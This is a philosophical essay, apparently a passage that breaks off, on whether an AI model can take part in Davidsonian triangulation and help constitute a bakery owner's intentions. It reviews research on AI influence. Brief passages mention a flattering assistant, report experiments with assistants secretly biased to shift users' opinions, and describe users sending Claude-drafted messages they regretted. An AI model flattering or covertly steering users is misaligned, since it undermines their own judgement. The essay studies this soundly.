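### Chatting, seeing and acting

| | Text-only chat | System with a camera | Agent that acts |
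|---|---|---|---|
| Similar groupings | Much like ours in words | Much like ours in pictures too, with odd exceptions | Depends on what it can read or see |
| Contact with shared objects | Direct only with text | Direct with whatever is in view | Direct with files; with other things through orders or machines |
| Response to the speaker's responses | Only to what she types | Also to what she visibly does | Also to what she changes or undoes |
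| Mutual understanding | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed, but with more evidence to go on |

The similarity requirement is the least problematic. Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, so the models group things much as we do. If Ines asks for something like rye bread, a chat system will suggest pumpernickel, not rice. Image-recognition systems also mostly agree with people, but their standard of similarity isn't quite ours, because researchers can alter a photograph in ways nobody would notice and make a system mistake a loaf for something else entirely. Still, Davidson required only that the two parties be similar enough, and Ines and the system would ordinarily agree about what is bread.

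Contact with objects is a harder condition for an AI system to meet. Suppose Ines types that her dough is too sticky and a text-only assistant suggests using less water. The dough caused her message, which caused the reply, so the dough is a cause of both. But the dough affects the assistant only through Ines's message, so the two of them have only one independent connection to it, and triangulation requires two.

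A camera lets the assistant observe a loaf independently of Ines. If she says the loaf is done, the assistant may detect that the crust is still pale. It can then track the loaf in two ways that may disagree, through the camera and through Ines, as Davidson's lionesses could track the gazelle.

An agent can also change the things it shares with Ines. Suppose it orders 200 kilograms of flour, she halves the order, and it halves the next one. Each has responded to the order and to what the other did about it. The agent doesn't need a camera for this, because the order is a digital record. The letter to the dairy and the spreadsheet for the second shop are also as directly available to the assistant as to her. Even a chat system has this kind of contact with a letter she pastes into the conversation. So an AI system might be able to triangulate with her about letters but not about dough.

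The requirement of mutual understanding remains. Ines can share an understanding with the assistant only if it means something by its replies, and Davidson argued that conversation alone can't establish that it does.

### What Turing's judge can't see

Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004) includes two essays from 1990 about thinking machines. The first, "Turing's Test", discusses Alan Turing's proposal that a judge should type questions to a hidden person and a hidden computer and then say which is which. Turing predicted in 1950 that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average judge for five minutes. Davidson thought Turing was probably right, but that fooling the judge wouldn't show that the computer could think.

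Davidson first simplifies the test, because the result of Turing's version depends partly on tricks and on how clever the human competitor is. In the simplified version, the judge questions a single object and decides whether it thinks. If it answers in good English and seems to know a lot about the world, Davidson accepts that this can't be an accident and that thought must be responsible for the answers. But the thought might be the programmer's. Perhaps the programmer knew what the words referred to and gave the machine only rules for connecting words with other words. The judge can't rule this out, because he can't see what in the world causes the machine to use one word rather than another.

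Davidson objects that the judge in Turing's test doesn't get to observe enough outward behaviour. This is nearly the opposite of the objection critics often make, that the test considers only outward behaviour. He has no objection to silicon. If his best friend turned out to be made of silicon, he says, he would change his mind about what people can be made of and go on thinking that his friend was a person.

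Davidson therefore lets the judge watch the machine respond to things, but finds that at first this isn't enough to settle what the machine means. Suppose it produces the words "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range. Imagine also a man who has only ever met "cogs", which look exactly like dogs but are a different kind of animal. When he sees his first dog he says "That's a dog", as we would, but he means that it is a cog, and he is wrong. What someone means therefore depends on how they came to use their words, as well as on what they are now disposed to say. We can usually guess a person's history at a glance, but the judge has to watch a machine for long enough to see some of its history happen.

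Davidson concluded that a machine could think, but only if it physically resembled a person in important ways and had a suitable history. Turing had suggested giving a computer sense organs and letting it learn as a child does because this might be an efficient way to build a thinking machine, whereas Davidson believed it was the only way.

The second essay, "Representation and Interpretation", adds that nothing can have just one belief. A computer may tell us that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays, but Davidson denies that it knows this, because it doesn't know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. It would need much of the basic information that people have before we could interpret it as believing anything.

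Davidson had already discussed a simpler machine in "Rational Animals". Someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better way to explain a missile's movements than to say it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes it can do so by turning. Davidson says this observer might be justified, but would be wrong. Even if Davidson can't say how the missile works, he knows better because he knows that its builders had the desires and beliefs the observer attributes to it. His explanation also doesn't attribute to the missile the capacity for rich behaviour that a thinking creature must have.

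### Does a machine without a history fail to think?

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, objects that a machine without the right history would lack certain concepts but might still think. He imagines Robo-John, a creature that behaves just like an ordinary man called John but formed by chance in a sandstorm. Robo-John can't mean Plato by "Plato", because nothing connects him with Plato. But someone who dreams about unicorns is thinking, even though unicorns don't exist. Kuczynski argues that a brain in a vat could also think, and could be as good at mathematics as its twin in a body. It could even understand what a leg is, because this only requires knowing what legs do.

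The dream is weak evidence against Davidson. The dreamer has seen horses and horns, and Davidson allowed that we can build new concepts out of ones we got from things we have encountered. The brain in a vat is a better example, but Kuczynski relies mainly on our conviction that a disembodied duplicate of Einstein's brain wouldn't be stupid. Many people will share this conviction, but Davidson would not, since he denied that Swampman had any thoughts.

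The bakery case doesn't depend on who is right about this. If Kuczynski is right, an assistant might be able to think about prime numbers without being able to think about the mill down the road, but it still couldn't triangulate with Ines on the mill.

### An assistant with a camera and a record

Now suppose that Ines's assistant has had a camera in the bakery for eighteen months, logs every delivery and places the orders itself. This assistant avoids some of Davidson's objections much better than others.

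The assistant largely avoids the complaint that the judge sees too little, because we can swap the rye for spelt to see whether it notices and check whether its orders change when the shelves are full. It does better still on breadth. Even a text-only system can now explain what a flight is, work out what day follows Tuesday and say what a passenger should do if she misses the plane. Davidson's remarks about the flight computer were fair in 1990 but don't describe current systems.

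The missile is a less suitable comparison than it seems. Its builders wanted to destroy aeroplanes, and that wish explains why it turns. Nobody at the company that made the assistant has any beliefs about Ines's mill, so we can't explain an order for rye flour by saying that an engineer wanted rye. The developers wanted a system useful to its users, and trained it without deciding what it should do in each bakery. But a defender of Davidson could look for the relevant beliefs among the many people whose writing about flour and bakeries was used to train it.

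The most difficult objection is still the one about the assistant's history. Developers usually train a model before they release it and don't retrain it for each customer, so the assistant learned to use "flour" before it had any contact with Ines. It may have kept nothing from the bakery except a file of notes that it consults. Davidson required that a thinking machine have learned from causal interactions with the world, and it's unclear whether consulting notes would meet this requirement. The same difficulty would arise for a person who couldn't form new memories but kept an excellent diary.

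The assistant's earlier training is also relevant. If developers trained it on photographs of dogs, then dogs caused the images it learned from. This differs from the case Davidson described, in which a programmer simply equips a machine to respond to dogs. But other people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so they, rather than the assistant, connected the word "dog" with the animal.

Another question is whether the assistant has the idea of error. Suppose the wrong grade of flour arrives and the assistant writes that it made a mistake, returns the sacks and changes the next order. Davidson saw nothing like this in the bird that leads people to honey. The written admission is weak evidence, because the training text contains many human apologies. The changed order is better evidence, though a simple stock-control program could also correct an order. The evidence would be more convincing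 if the assistant also worked out why it had chosen the wrong grade and avoided similar mistakes with butter and eggs.

### Do its words refer to anything?

Perhaps the assistant's words can be about flour even if it has never had any contact with flour. Most of us can talk about people and places we know only from reading. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask us to imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. He has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong, because Gödel proved this. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano.

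According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the history of the word "Peano" among the people Luke got it from connects his use of it with Peano, even though he couldn't tell Peano from Gödel. The words in a language model's training text have that history too. Mandelkern and Linzen don't conclude that the model's words refer, because that depends on whether the model belongs to our speech community in the relevant way. To show that isolation needn't prevent someone from belonging, they imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber and learned to communicate through a screen. We would probably accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. But we may be so willing to include him because he is human.

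In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) replies that a word's history isn't enough to determine what it refers to. The history can explain why our word "water" refers to H2O and not to the liquid on Twin Earth, which played no part in that history, but it can't explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen, which was in every sample of water anyone ever talked about. Deferring to chemists doesn't help, because they use "water" more or less strictly depending on the experiment. The problem resembles Davidson's difficulty over whether a child's word is about the table, its colour or its flat top.

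This is a good objection to the view that history alone gives words their reference. But if people have already settled that "water" refers to water and not to oxygen, a language model only has to inherit that reference. Ostertag points out that inheriting a word also has conditions. On Saul Kripke's influential account, someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Ostertag accepts that if language models can have such intentions, or don't need them, nothing in principle prevents their words from referring.

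Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that language models don't need intentions to refer to things by name. Kripke required a speaker to intend to use a name for the same thing as the person they learned it from, which excludes cases such as hearing the name "Napoleon" and giving it to a pet aardvark. This intention keeps the new use continuous with the old one. Koch thinks training does the same for a language model, since developers build it to use words as the training text does. On this view, names in its output can refer to the same people as ours, even if the model has no mental states.

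The philosopher Fintan Mallory disagrees. Koch reports Mallory's view that the machine doesn't intentionally repeat anything, so its output has no real meaning and treating it as meaningful is a useful fiction. On this view, when Ines reads that a mill closes at noon, she is in effect going along with a pretence that somebody has told her so. The pretence is useful because the mill does close at noon.

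Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, also think that meaning requires intentions that these systems lack. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a sports bat and naturally assumes she means that. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most of us to judge that what she said was false, so her intention must count for more than the most natural interpretation.

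"Local" is at least as open to different readings as "bat". If the assistant has no intentions, then when it writes that it has found local butter, nothing about the assistant settles whether this means butter from nearby cows or butter on sale nearby. In discussing the word "tall", Hattiangadi and Schoubye set aside cases in which the system relies on what the user has written. The assistant is replying to Ines, so perhaps its "local" means whatever she meant when she asked. In that case, she gave the assistant's word its meaning, so the assistant's message can't be what gave her word its meaning.

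Mandelkern and Linzen doubt that ambiguity is such a problem. They cite evidence that a language model's internal representation of an ambiguous word differs according to its sense, so we could often tell whether "kiwi" in its output was about the fruit or the bird. If that difference also affects what the model goes on to write about the kiwi, it would serve much of the same function as Sita's intention, though this doesn't prove that the model intends anything.

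The word "flour" in a baking manual refers to flour, but nobody triangulates with a manual. Even if the assistant's word also refers to flour, the assistant must respond to both the flour and Ines to be the second party. The debate about reference is therefore only partly relevant to Davidson's condition.

### Convergence by degrees

We can ask how far a person's and a machine's responses have a convergent cause without first deciding whether the machine thinks. They have one to the extent that each responds to the same object partly in light of how the other responds to it. A robot vacuum cleaner responds to dirt and to its owner's pressing a button. But it doesn't treat a patch of dirt differently because she has glanced at it and shrugged, so their responses hardly converge.

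We could test Ines's assistant by changing one cause of its answer at a time. She could make the same remark about a pale loaf and a burnt one, then make different remarks about the same loaf. If the answer depends only on the loaf, the assistant isn't responding to her. If it agrees with whatever she says, it isn't responding to the loaf its camera shows. An assistant that flatters its user is therefore a poor second party, even if it seems attentive. The same test applies to Ines, because she might stop looking at the loaves if the assistant is usually right.

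Treating convergence as a matter of degree fits Davidson's remark that thoughtfulness is a matter of degree, as in a growing child. But the lionesses' responses also converge, and he denied that the lionesses had thoughts. We also can't measure convergence by how naturally people treat a machine as having purposes, because people easily come to think of even a vacuum cleaner as looking for crumbs.

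### Full party, partial party or relay

Suppose first that the assistant is a full party, which meets every condition and has thoughts of its own. It could then take the place of a human partner in Davidson's account, and a child who had only ever had such a system for company could learn to think. This would still leave open exactly what it would contribute to an adult's intention. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, present a version of interpretationism that supports the view that the assistant is a full party. On this version, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. The explanation must be accurate enough, cover a wide range of circumstances and make predictions easy to derive.

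An assistant that runs the bakery's orders might well pass. If we suppose it wants to stay within budget and believes the mill closes at noon, we can easily predict that it will order in the morning. Nobody could predict this by inspecting the billions of numbers that make up the model. Davidson's missile doesn't refute such a view, because Lederman and Mahowald also accept that an observer can be wrong if there is a better explanation. But Davidson required the right kind of history as well as a good explanation of present behaviour, and it is uncertain whether the assistant's history would qualify.

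The assistant might instead be a partial party. It would respond to some of the same things as Ines, and to her responses, but its understanding would be missing or in doubt. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, asks whether systems without minds, intentions or conscious experience can really take part in linguistic practice. If they can to some extent, their contribution will vary with the subject. The assistant could be nearly as good a partner as a colleague for editing a letter, but a poor one for discussing how a crumb should feel. Ines would have to supply the understanding that the assistant lacked. She may be able to do so because she learned to speak from other people, but a child still learning to speak could not.

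A relay is different, because it only passes on other people's responses. When Ines asks a text-only assistant about stone-ground flour, the reply depends on what has been written by millers and bakers who have handled flour. Lederman and Mahowald compare this view of language models with a library or a photocopier. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare. They argue that a model can pass on meaning even in new sentences, such as "Plato was born in 1564". Their reason is that the way it combines words depends on the training text making sense, so a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

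If language models had no world of their own to speak about, that would fit this view. *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* uses Davidson's work to criticise the suggestion that language models create separate, self-enclosed worlds. A relay also needn't stop Ines from thinking about the mill itself, just as the television needn't stop Ludwig's two viewers from thinking about the events in the news.

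If the assistant is a relay, the second parties are the people whose words it passes on. But most of them can't complete a triangle with Ines, because they have never responded to anything she did. A baker who described sticky dough online ten years ago wasn't reacting to hers. The assistant does react, but on this view it is only a channel. The exception is someone who answers her through it, such as the miller when the assistant forwards her question to him. Otherwise the assistant can inform and persuade her, as a library can, but it can't contribute to her thoughts as a partner in Davidson's sense.

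New names are a problem for the pure relay view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and invent a name for them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The figure was apparently Robespierre, but the model couldn't have inherited the name from anyone who had used it for him. Perhaps the person who wrote the prompt fixed the name's reference by intending it to apply to whoever the story described. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a random process had produced the same prompt.

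Suppose Ines's assistant starts calling the five mills within fifty kilometres "the ring", and she adopts the name. Nobody has used it for those mills before, so the assistant isn't passing on an existing use. But her case differs from the random prompt case because she reads the name, sees which mills it covers and intends to keep using it for them. Her intention may be enough to give the name a meaning in the bakery, whether or not the assistant meant anything by it.

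The relay view therefore seems roughly right for a text-only assistant when the topic is flour or mills, but less so when it is the letters the assistant edits with her. An assistant that watches the oven, places orders and adjusts to her corrections has its own contact with some of the things they discuss, so it is at least a partial party. Whether it is a full party depends on whether its training and eighteen months of records amount to the kind of history Davidson required, and he admitted that exactly what kind was unclear.

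## What do studies show about how AI conversation shapes words, views and plans?

Ines's case assumes that a person could discuss her plans almost only with an AI system, and that after eighteen months she might speak and plan differently because of it. Surveys give some idea of how common her situation is. Experiments have measured how much AI systems change people's words and opinions, though mostly over minutes rather than months.

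### How many people talk mainly to an AI?

The polling company Gallup surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 68 per cent had asked AI for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion. But about 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so even if everyone without one used an AI companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have a close friend. Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup couldn't tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, AI had made them lonelier, or neither.

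The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,211 children and teenagers aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit. It found that 36 per cent of 9-year-olds and 73 per cent of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot. Those who had used one the day before the survey spent about an hour with it, while a typical teenager spends about eight hours a day on screen entertainment. Even the youngest of these children had been talking to people for years, unlike a child who has only ever had a machine for company.

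These surveys measured whether people use AI, how often and what for. To find out whether an AI is someone's main interlocutor, researchers would have to ask about the last few plans that person made and whom they discussed them with. A survey by the Christian youth organisation Young Life came a little closer. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that most respondents with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. But they may still discuss most things with other friends. Asking an AI for advice is common, but Ines's situation is probably still unusual.

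### Do people pick up an AI system's words?

The best evidence about words comes from *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), since extended with data up to April 2026. Early versions of ChatGPT greatly overused certain words, such as "delve". A rise in "delve" in writing might only mean that people were pasting in ChatGPT's text, so the researchers studied speech, transcribing 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged to be unscripted.

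They then estimated how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had not been released. To do this, they combined words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids so that their combined frequency rose and fell with that of "delve" over the six years before the release. In science and technology podcasts, 13 to 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44 per cent more common than this estimate (95 per cent confidence interval 22 to 63 per cent). The rise was smaller in education and business podcasts, and absent in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, although the evidence was strong for only 13 of these.

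Use of "delve" later fell below its estimated level, around the time people began to joke about it as a sign of AI writing and newer models stopped overusing it. Use of "boast" and "meticulous" stayed elevated. So speakers can drop a word once they notice where it comes from, but they are less likely to do so with a word as ordinary as "local".

Other studies provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared podcast conversations from before and after 2022, using about 11 million words from each period. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and 6 less common, whereas their synonyms were almost evenly split. The overall rise was statistically significant, but the researchers leave open whether AI caused it. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that, on average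 across languages, such words became 15.1 per cent more common in news writing between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, while comparison words became 4.5 per cent less common. But journalists may have used AI to write some of those articles, so this doesn't show that the words had entered anyone's own vocabulary.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people, which is more informative about individuals. Each participant played a game in which a chatbot described one of six pictures and the participant had to work out which one it was. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use one randomly chosen word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup". Participants then did three minutes of arithmetic and puzzles before describing new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used a given word 58 per cent of the time if the chatbot had used it and 23 per cent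 if the chatbot had used its synonym. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words. The effect was about as large as in studies of conversations between people, so a human partner might have had the same influence.

This experiment measured which word people chose a few minutes later, and it was well designed for that purpose. But a person who says "mug" instead of "cup" presumably has the same object in mind, so the content of the thought probably didn't change with the word. With Ines, the meaning may have changed while the word stayed the same. She says "local" throughout, so a researcher who counted her words would find no change.

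*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* comes closer to measuring how people apply a word. Participants judged whether a group of 12 faces was more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They changed their own answer 33 per cent of the time when the algorithm disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Working with the algorithm also made people's own judgements more biased. The faces may have come to look different to them, or they may have begun to apply the word "sad" more readily. Davidson had the same difficulty deciding whether he was wrong about the colour green or used the word differently from other people.

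### Do people adopt an AI system's opinions?

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) reports the experiment that began this line of research. It asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

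Participants who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. Some of this was convenience, since people who wrote quickly followed the assistant more. But in a survey after the task, without any suggestions, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Both effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

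The researchers waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought *before* it, because asking beforehand might have made people feel committed to their opinions. The assistant affected these answers too, by 14 per cent of a standard deviation. Since the researchers assigned people at random, the groups are unlikely to have started out so different. It is more likely that some people misremembered their earlier opinion after a few minutes with the assistant. If so, we should be cautious about what Ines says she wanted eighteen months ago.

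Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and voting rights for felons, and people might have firmer views about these than about social media. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

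Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than arguments written in advance. People may persuade themselves by writing the view down, but this can't be the whole explanation if, as Particle.news reports, they shifted even when they didn't accept the suggested text. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, says in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

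Both studies measured opinions that people stated in a survey soon after writing. In 2023 the team was still investigating how long the effect lasts, and a brief change of opinion would matter much less than one that someone acts on a year later. The researchers also made the assistants far more one-sided than ordinary ones, to find out what was possible. We can't infer from these results how much an assistant like Ines's, which didn't argue for any view, would change what she thinks.

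### What happens to people's plans?

The most relevant evidence on plans comes from real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, in one week of December 2025. They used Claude to rate each conversation so that nobody had to read private messages. The ratings assessed whether a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, value judgements that weren't really their own, or actions that didn't fit their values.

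Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. With moderate cases included, the figure was about 8 per cent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1 per cent for software development. These are rates of *potential* harm. In a typical case, a user keeps asking what to say to a partner and apparently sends whatever Claude writes, which might suit the user.

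The researchers also looked for evidence that harm had actually occurred, and found signs of actions that didn't fit the user's values in 0.018 per cent of conversations, about 270 of the 1.5 million. Some users had sent a relative or former partner messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me", or that they should have trusted their own intuition. These users had their own standard by which the message was wrong, even if they only became aware of it after sending the message. So the AI had influenced what they did without making it what they wanted.

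Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. They therefore regard their figures as a probable lower bound, and point out that people can lose themselves in a relationship for years without realising it. Their check on Claude's ratings was also rather lenient. More than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. Users' approval is also weak evidence of whether a conversation was harmless. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got *more* thumbs-up ratings than average, while those in which people seemed to regret what they had done got fewer.

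In this study, a conversation in which Claude "helps clarify goals" while the user stays in charge gets the lowest rating for distorted action, which is "none". Ines's conversations would probably all get this rating, because she never asked the assistant to decide for her, and it only compared mills and worked out costs. This is a reasonable way to find harm, but it doesn't distinguish between helping someone express a goal she already has and helping her settle one that was still open. The researchers say that each person must discover their values for themselves, which suggests that they had the first in mind.

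The study therefore measured what people asked for, what they apparently did and whether they soon regretted it, but not any intention that lasted after the conversation. Ines has no regrets, but we would expect that whether she always intended to buy from nearby suppliers, was talked into it, or came to intend it through the conversations themselves.

### Why these studies can't tell influence from constitution

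Random assignment is an excellent way to show that an assistant made a difference to a person's intention. But it doesn't tell us whether the assistant only caused the difference or helped to constitute the intention, since either would make a difference. Similarly, an experiment could show that mosquitoes cause marks on the skin, but we know that a mark has to come from a mosquito to be a mosquito bite because of what we count as a mosquito bite, not because of the data.

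No experiment can also make the comparison we need, which would keep Ines's body as it is now and remove only the assistant from her history. In a real experiment, people who use different assistants end up with different memories and habits. If their intentions then differ, someone who thinks that intentions depend only on what is in a person's head can explain the difference as well as Davidson can.

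The existing studies also rely on their questions meaning the same thing to everyone, a problem that better design could reduce. Suppose someone has just written five sentences, with an assistant's help, about how social media keeps families in touch. When she is then asked whether social media is good for society, she may say yes because she has changed her mind. Or she may now take the question to be mainly about families, and she might have said yes to that question an hour earlier. Researchers can't tell from a single survey answer which explanation is right.

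### A study that would come closer

A better study would recruit people like Ines in her first week, such as owners of small food businesses who say they want to "keep it local" but haven't said much more. Before they used any assistant, the researchers would show them sixty short cases. For example, a mill seventy kilometres away offers them flour, or a shop across town falls vacant. For each case, participants would say whether it was local and, separately, whether accepting would spoil their plans. They could also answer "don't know". A week later they would judge the same cases again, so the researchers could tell firm answers from guesses.

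The researchers would then randomly assign them to three groups for six months. One group would have an assistant that took "local" to refer to where supplies come from, and another would have an assistant that took it to refer to where the business trades. Neither assistant would argue for its interpretation, and they would otherwise be equally helpful. The third group would get a weekly bulletin of what the first assistant had written to somebody else. They would read much the same material, but it wouldn't respond to anything they did. Davidson's triangle requires each party to respond to the other, so this group would help show whether people need that response or whether reading is enough.

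After six months the researchers would take the assistants and bulletins away. A month later, they would test everyone on cases that had never come up in the conversations, ask again about the word and the plan, and offer a real choice, such as a voucher for either a delivery from a nearby mill or advertising in the participant's own neighbourhood. They would repeat the tests three months after that, because the aim is to find intentions that last.

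| Result without the assistant | Most natural explanation |
|---|---|
| The two assistant groups apply "local" differently but agree about what would spoil their plans | They learned different ways of speaking |
| They differ about plans, mainly in the kinds of case where people had firm answers at the start | The assistants changed plans that people already had |
| They differ about plans, mainly in the kinds of case where people had no firm answer at the start | The assistants helped to settle something that was open |
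| They differed while using the assistants but no longer do | They were adapting to a particular listener |
| The bulletin group changed as much as the first assistant's group | Reading was enough, and the assistant's responses added little |

If the assistants had an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, as in the 2023 writing experiment, the study would need about 400 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and more to allow for dropouts. The study would also raise an ethical problem, because the assistants might change what people did with their own businesses. Participants would have to agree to this in advance, but telling them exactly which word the study was about would spoil the results. The researchers could use plans with lower stakes, such as how to lay out a garden, but people might not care enough about those plans to stick to them.

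Even the third result in the table would leave two possibilities. The assistant might have caused people to settle an open question for themselves, as a good book could have done. Or their exchanges with it might be part of what makes their intentions concern suppliers rather than shops. If the bulletin had no such effect, that would somewhat favour the second possibility, but the assistant might simply be more persuasive because it replies.

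## Is the AI constituting the intention or only influencing it?

Even a perfect experiment couldn't tell us whether the assistant only led Ines to settle on buying from nearby suppliers or is part of what makes this her intention. For that we need an argument, and triangulation suggests a short one:

1. What a person's thoughts are about depends partly on interactions with those the person communicates with.
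2. Ines communicates mainly with her assistant.
3. Therefore, the assistant partly constitutes what Ines's thoughts, including her intentions, are about.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because Davidson's argument supports the opening premise only in the sense that a thinker must have interacted with *somebody* at *some* time. Verheggen says that a speaker must have used at least some of her words in triangulating situations, and Ines did that as a small child. Similarly, suppose nobody in Ines's town can marry without dealing with a registrar. If she now shares a flat with a registrar other than the one who married her, and talks to him more than to anyone else, he is still no part of what makes her married.

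The argument also assumes that anyone Ines talks with a lot has a large share in fixing the content of her thoughts. Suppose she exchanges 10,000 messages with the assistant over eighteen months, nearly all of them about prices and deliveries and written using concepts she already had. She also spends an afternoon with a miller, who teaches her to recognise stone-ground flour, which she could previously think of only as whatever millers call by that name. The miller may have contributed more to the content of her plans than the assistant did.

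We can repair the argument by applying it to one concept at a time. If Ines acquired a concept by learning to use a word as the assistant uses it, then the assistant partly constitutes the content of any intention she forms using that concept. This version is much more plausible, but it applies only where there is such a concept. If the assistant merely prompted her to combine concepts she already had, it caused her new thought but need not have helped to constitute its content.

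### Four claims and a test

Someone who says that an AI helps to constitute a person's intentions could mean at least four things:

1. Without the AI, the person would have no intentions at all.
2. The AI fixes what the person's basic concepts, such as *shop* and *flour*, are about.
3. The AI supplies or sharpens particular concepts that the person uses in making plans.
4. The AI's verdict about what the person intends makes it true that they intend it.

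To test these claims, imagine two Ineses whose bodies have been exactly alike at every moment of their lives. They live in similar towns with similar mills, but one of them, Twin Ines, has a different assistant. Because their bodies are always alike, the two assistants must send the same messages at the same times. An assistant can influence Ines only through what reaches her body, so if the twins still have different intentions, influence can't explain the difference.

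The assistants must therefore differ in some way that neither woman can detect. They might keep different private notes, or use the same words for different things. In the most extreme version, Twin Ines's assistant is a broken program whose random text always happens to match what the real assistant writes to Ines, which is an absurd coincidence but no less likely than Swampman.

After one minute, Ines has told the assistant that she wants to "keep it local", and it has replied once. Both twins have spent the same decades dealing with other people, so both have intentions and the same basic concepts. If it is still open whether Ines wants to keep the shop to one neighbourhood or buy from nearby suppliers, it is open for her twin too.

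But there can already be one difference between them. Suppose two mills, one to the north and one to the south, are both called Ashby Mill, and neither twin has heard of either. Each assistant replies that Ashby Mill sells rye, but Ines's assistant has looked up the northern mill and her twin's the southern one. If both women then decide to buy rye from Ashby Mill, Ines arguably intends to buy it from the northern mill and her twin from the southern one. So an assistant can help to fix what an intention is about within a minute, at least if it can pass on a name. But a phone book that listed only one of the mills could do the same without any triangulation.

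Now suppose Ines's assistant searches within fifty kilometres whenever she asks for something local, while her twin's searches within fifty miles (about eighty kilometres). Neither assistant ever mentions a distance. For a year, no supplier happens to lie between the two limits, so the searches give the same results. Then a mill opens seventy kilometres away. Does buying from it fit the twins' plans?

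On Davidson's account, what each twin intends depends on what she and her assistant have responded to together, not on what the assistant means by the word. Each twin has discussed the same kinds of mills with her assistant, and each would say the same thing if someone showed her the new one. So the new mill fits both women's plans, fits neither, or is equally open for both. This changes if Ines means by "local" whatever the assistant means, as the person who asks about a cormorant wants to use the word as the speaker does. Then the new mill counts as local for her twin but not for her, and the assistant's usage does help to constitute what she intends, but only because she has chosen to defer to it.

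The case of the broken program answers the original question most clearly. After a year of its random messages, Twin Ines has also learned to distinguish where a bakery sells from where it buys, has signed a contract with a mill, and is thinking about a second shop. It would be strange to deny that she intends to buy from nearby suppliers. She already had the concepts she needed, and people often settle open plans without anyone else, for example by writing a list. Some of her other thoughts do go wrong. If she intends to follow "the assistant's advice", for example, there is no advice for her intention to be about. But her intention about suppliers doesn't depend on whether anything was really responding to her. So the assistant seems to have influenced Ines's intention about suppliers without helping to constitute it.

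Even if Ines's plan was open at the start, Davidson's argument doesn't support the objection that only an exchange with another party could settle what it was. Verheggen allows that someone who has learned to speak can mean *table* without having triangulated on tables. If so, it would be odd if such a speaker needed a partner to decide where to buy flour.

### A child raised with an AI interlocutor

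The claim that an AI constitutes someone's intentions is strongest if the twins have had only a machine for company since birth. Suppose a machine raises Ines. It sees the tables she sees, reacts to them, and notices how she reacts. Twin Ines grows up with a machine that makes the same sounds and movements, but again only by coincidence, because it responds to nothing.

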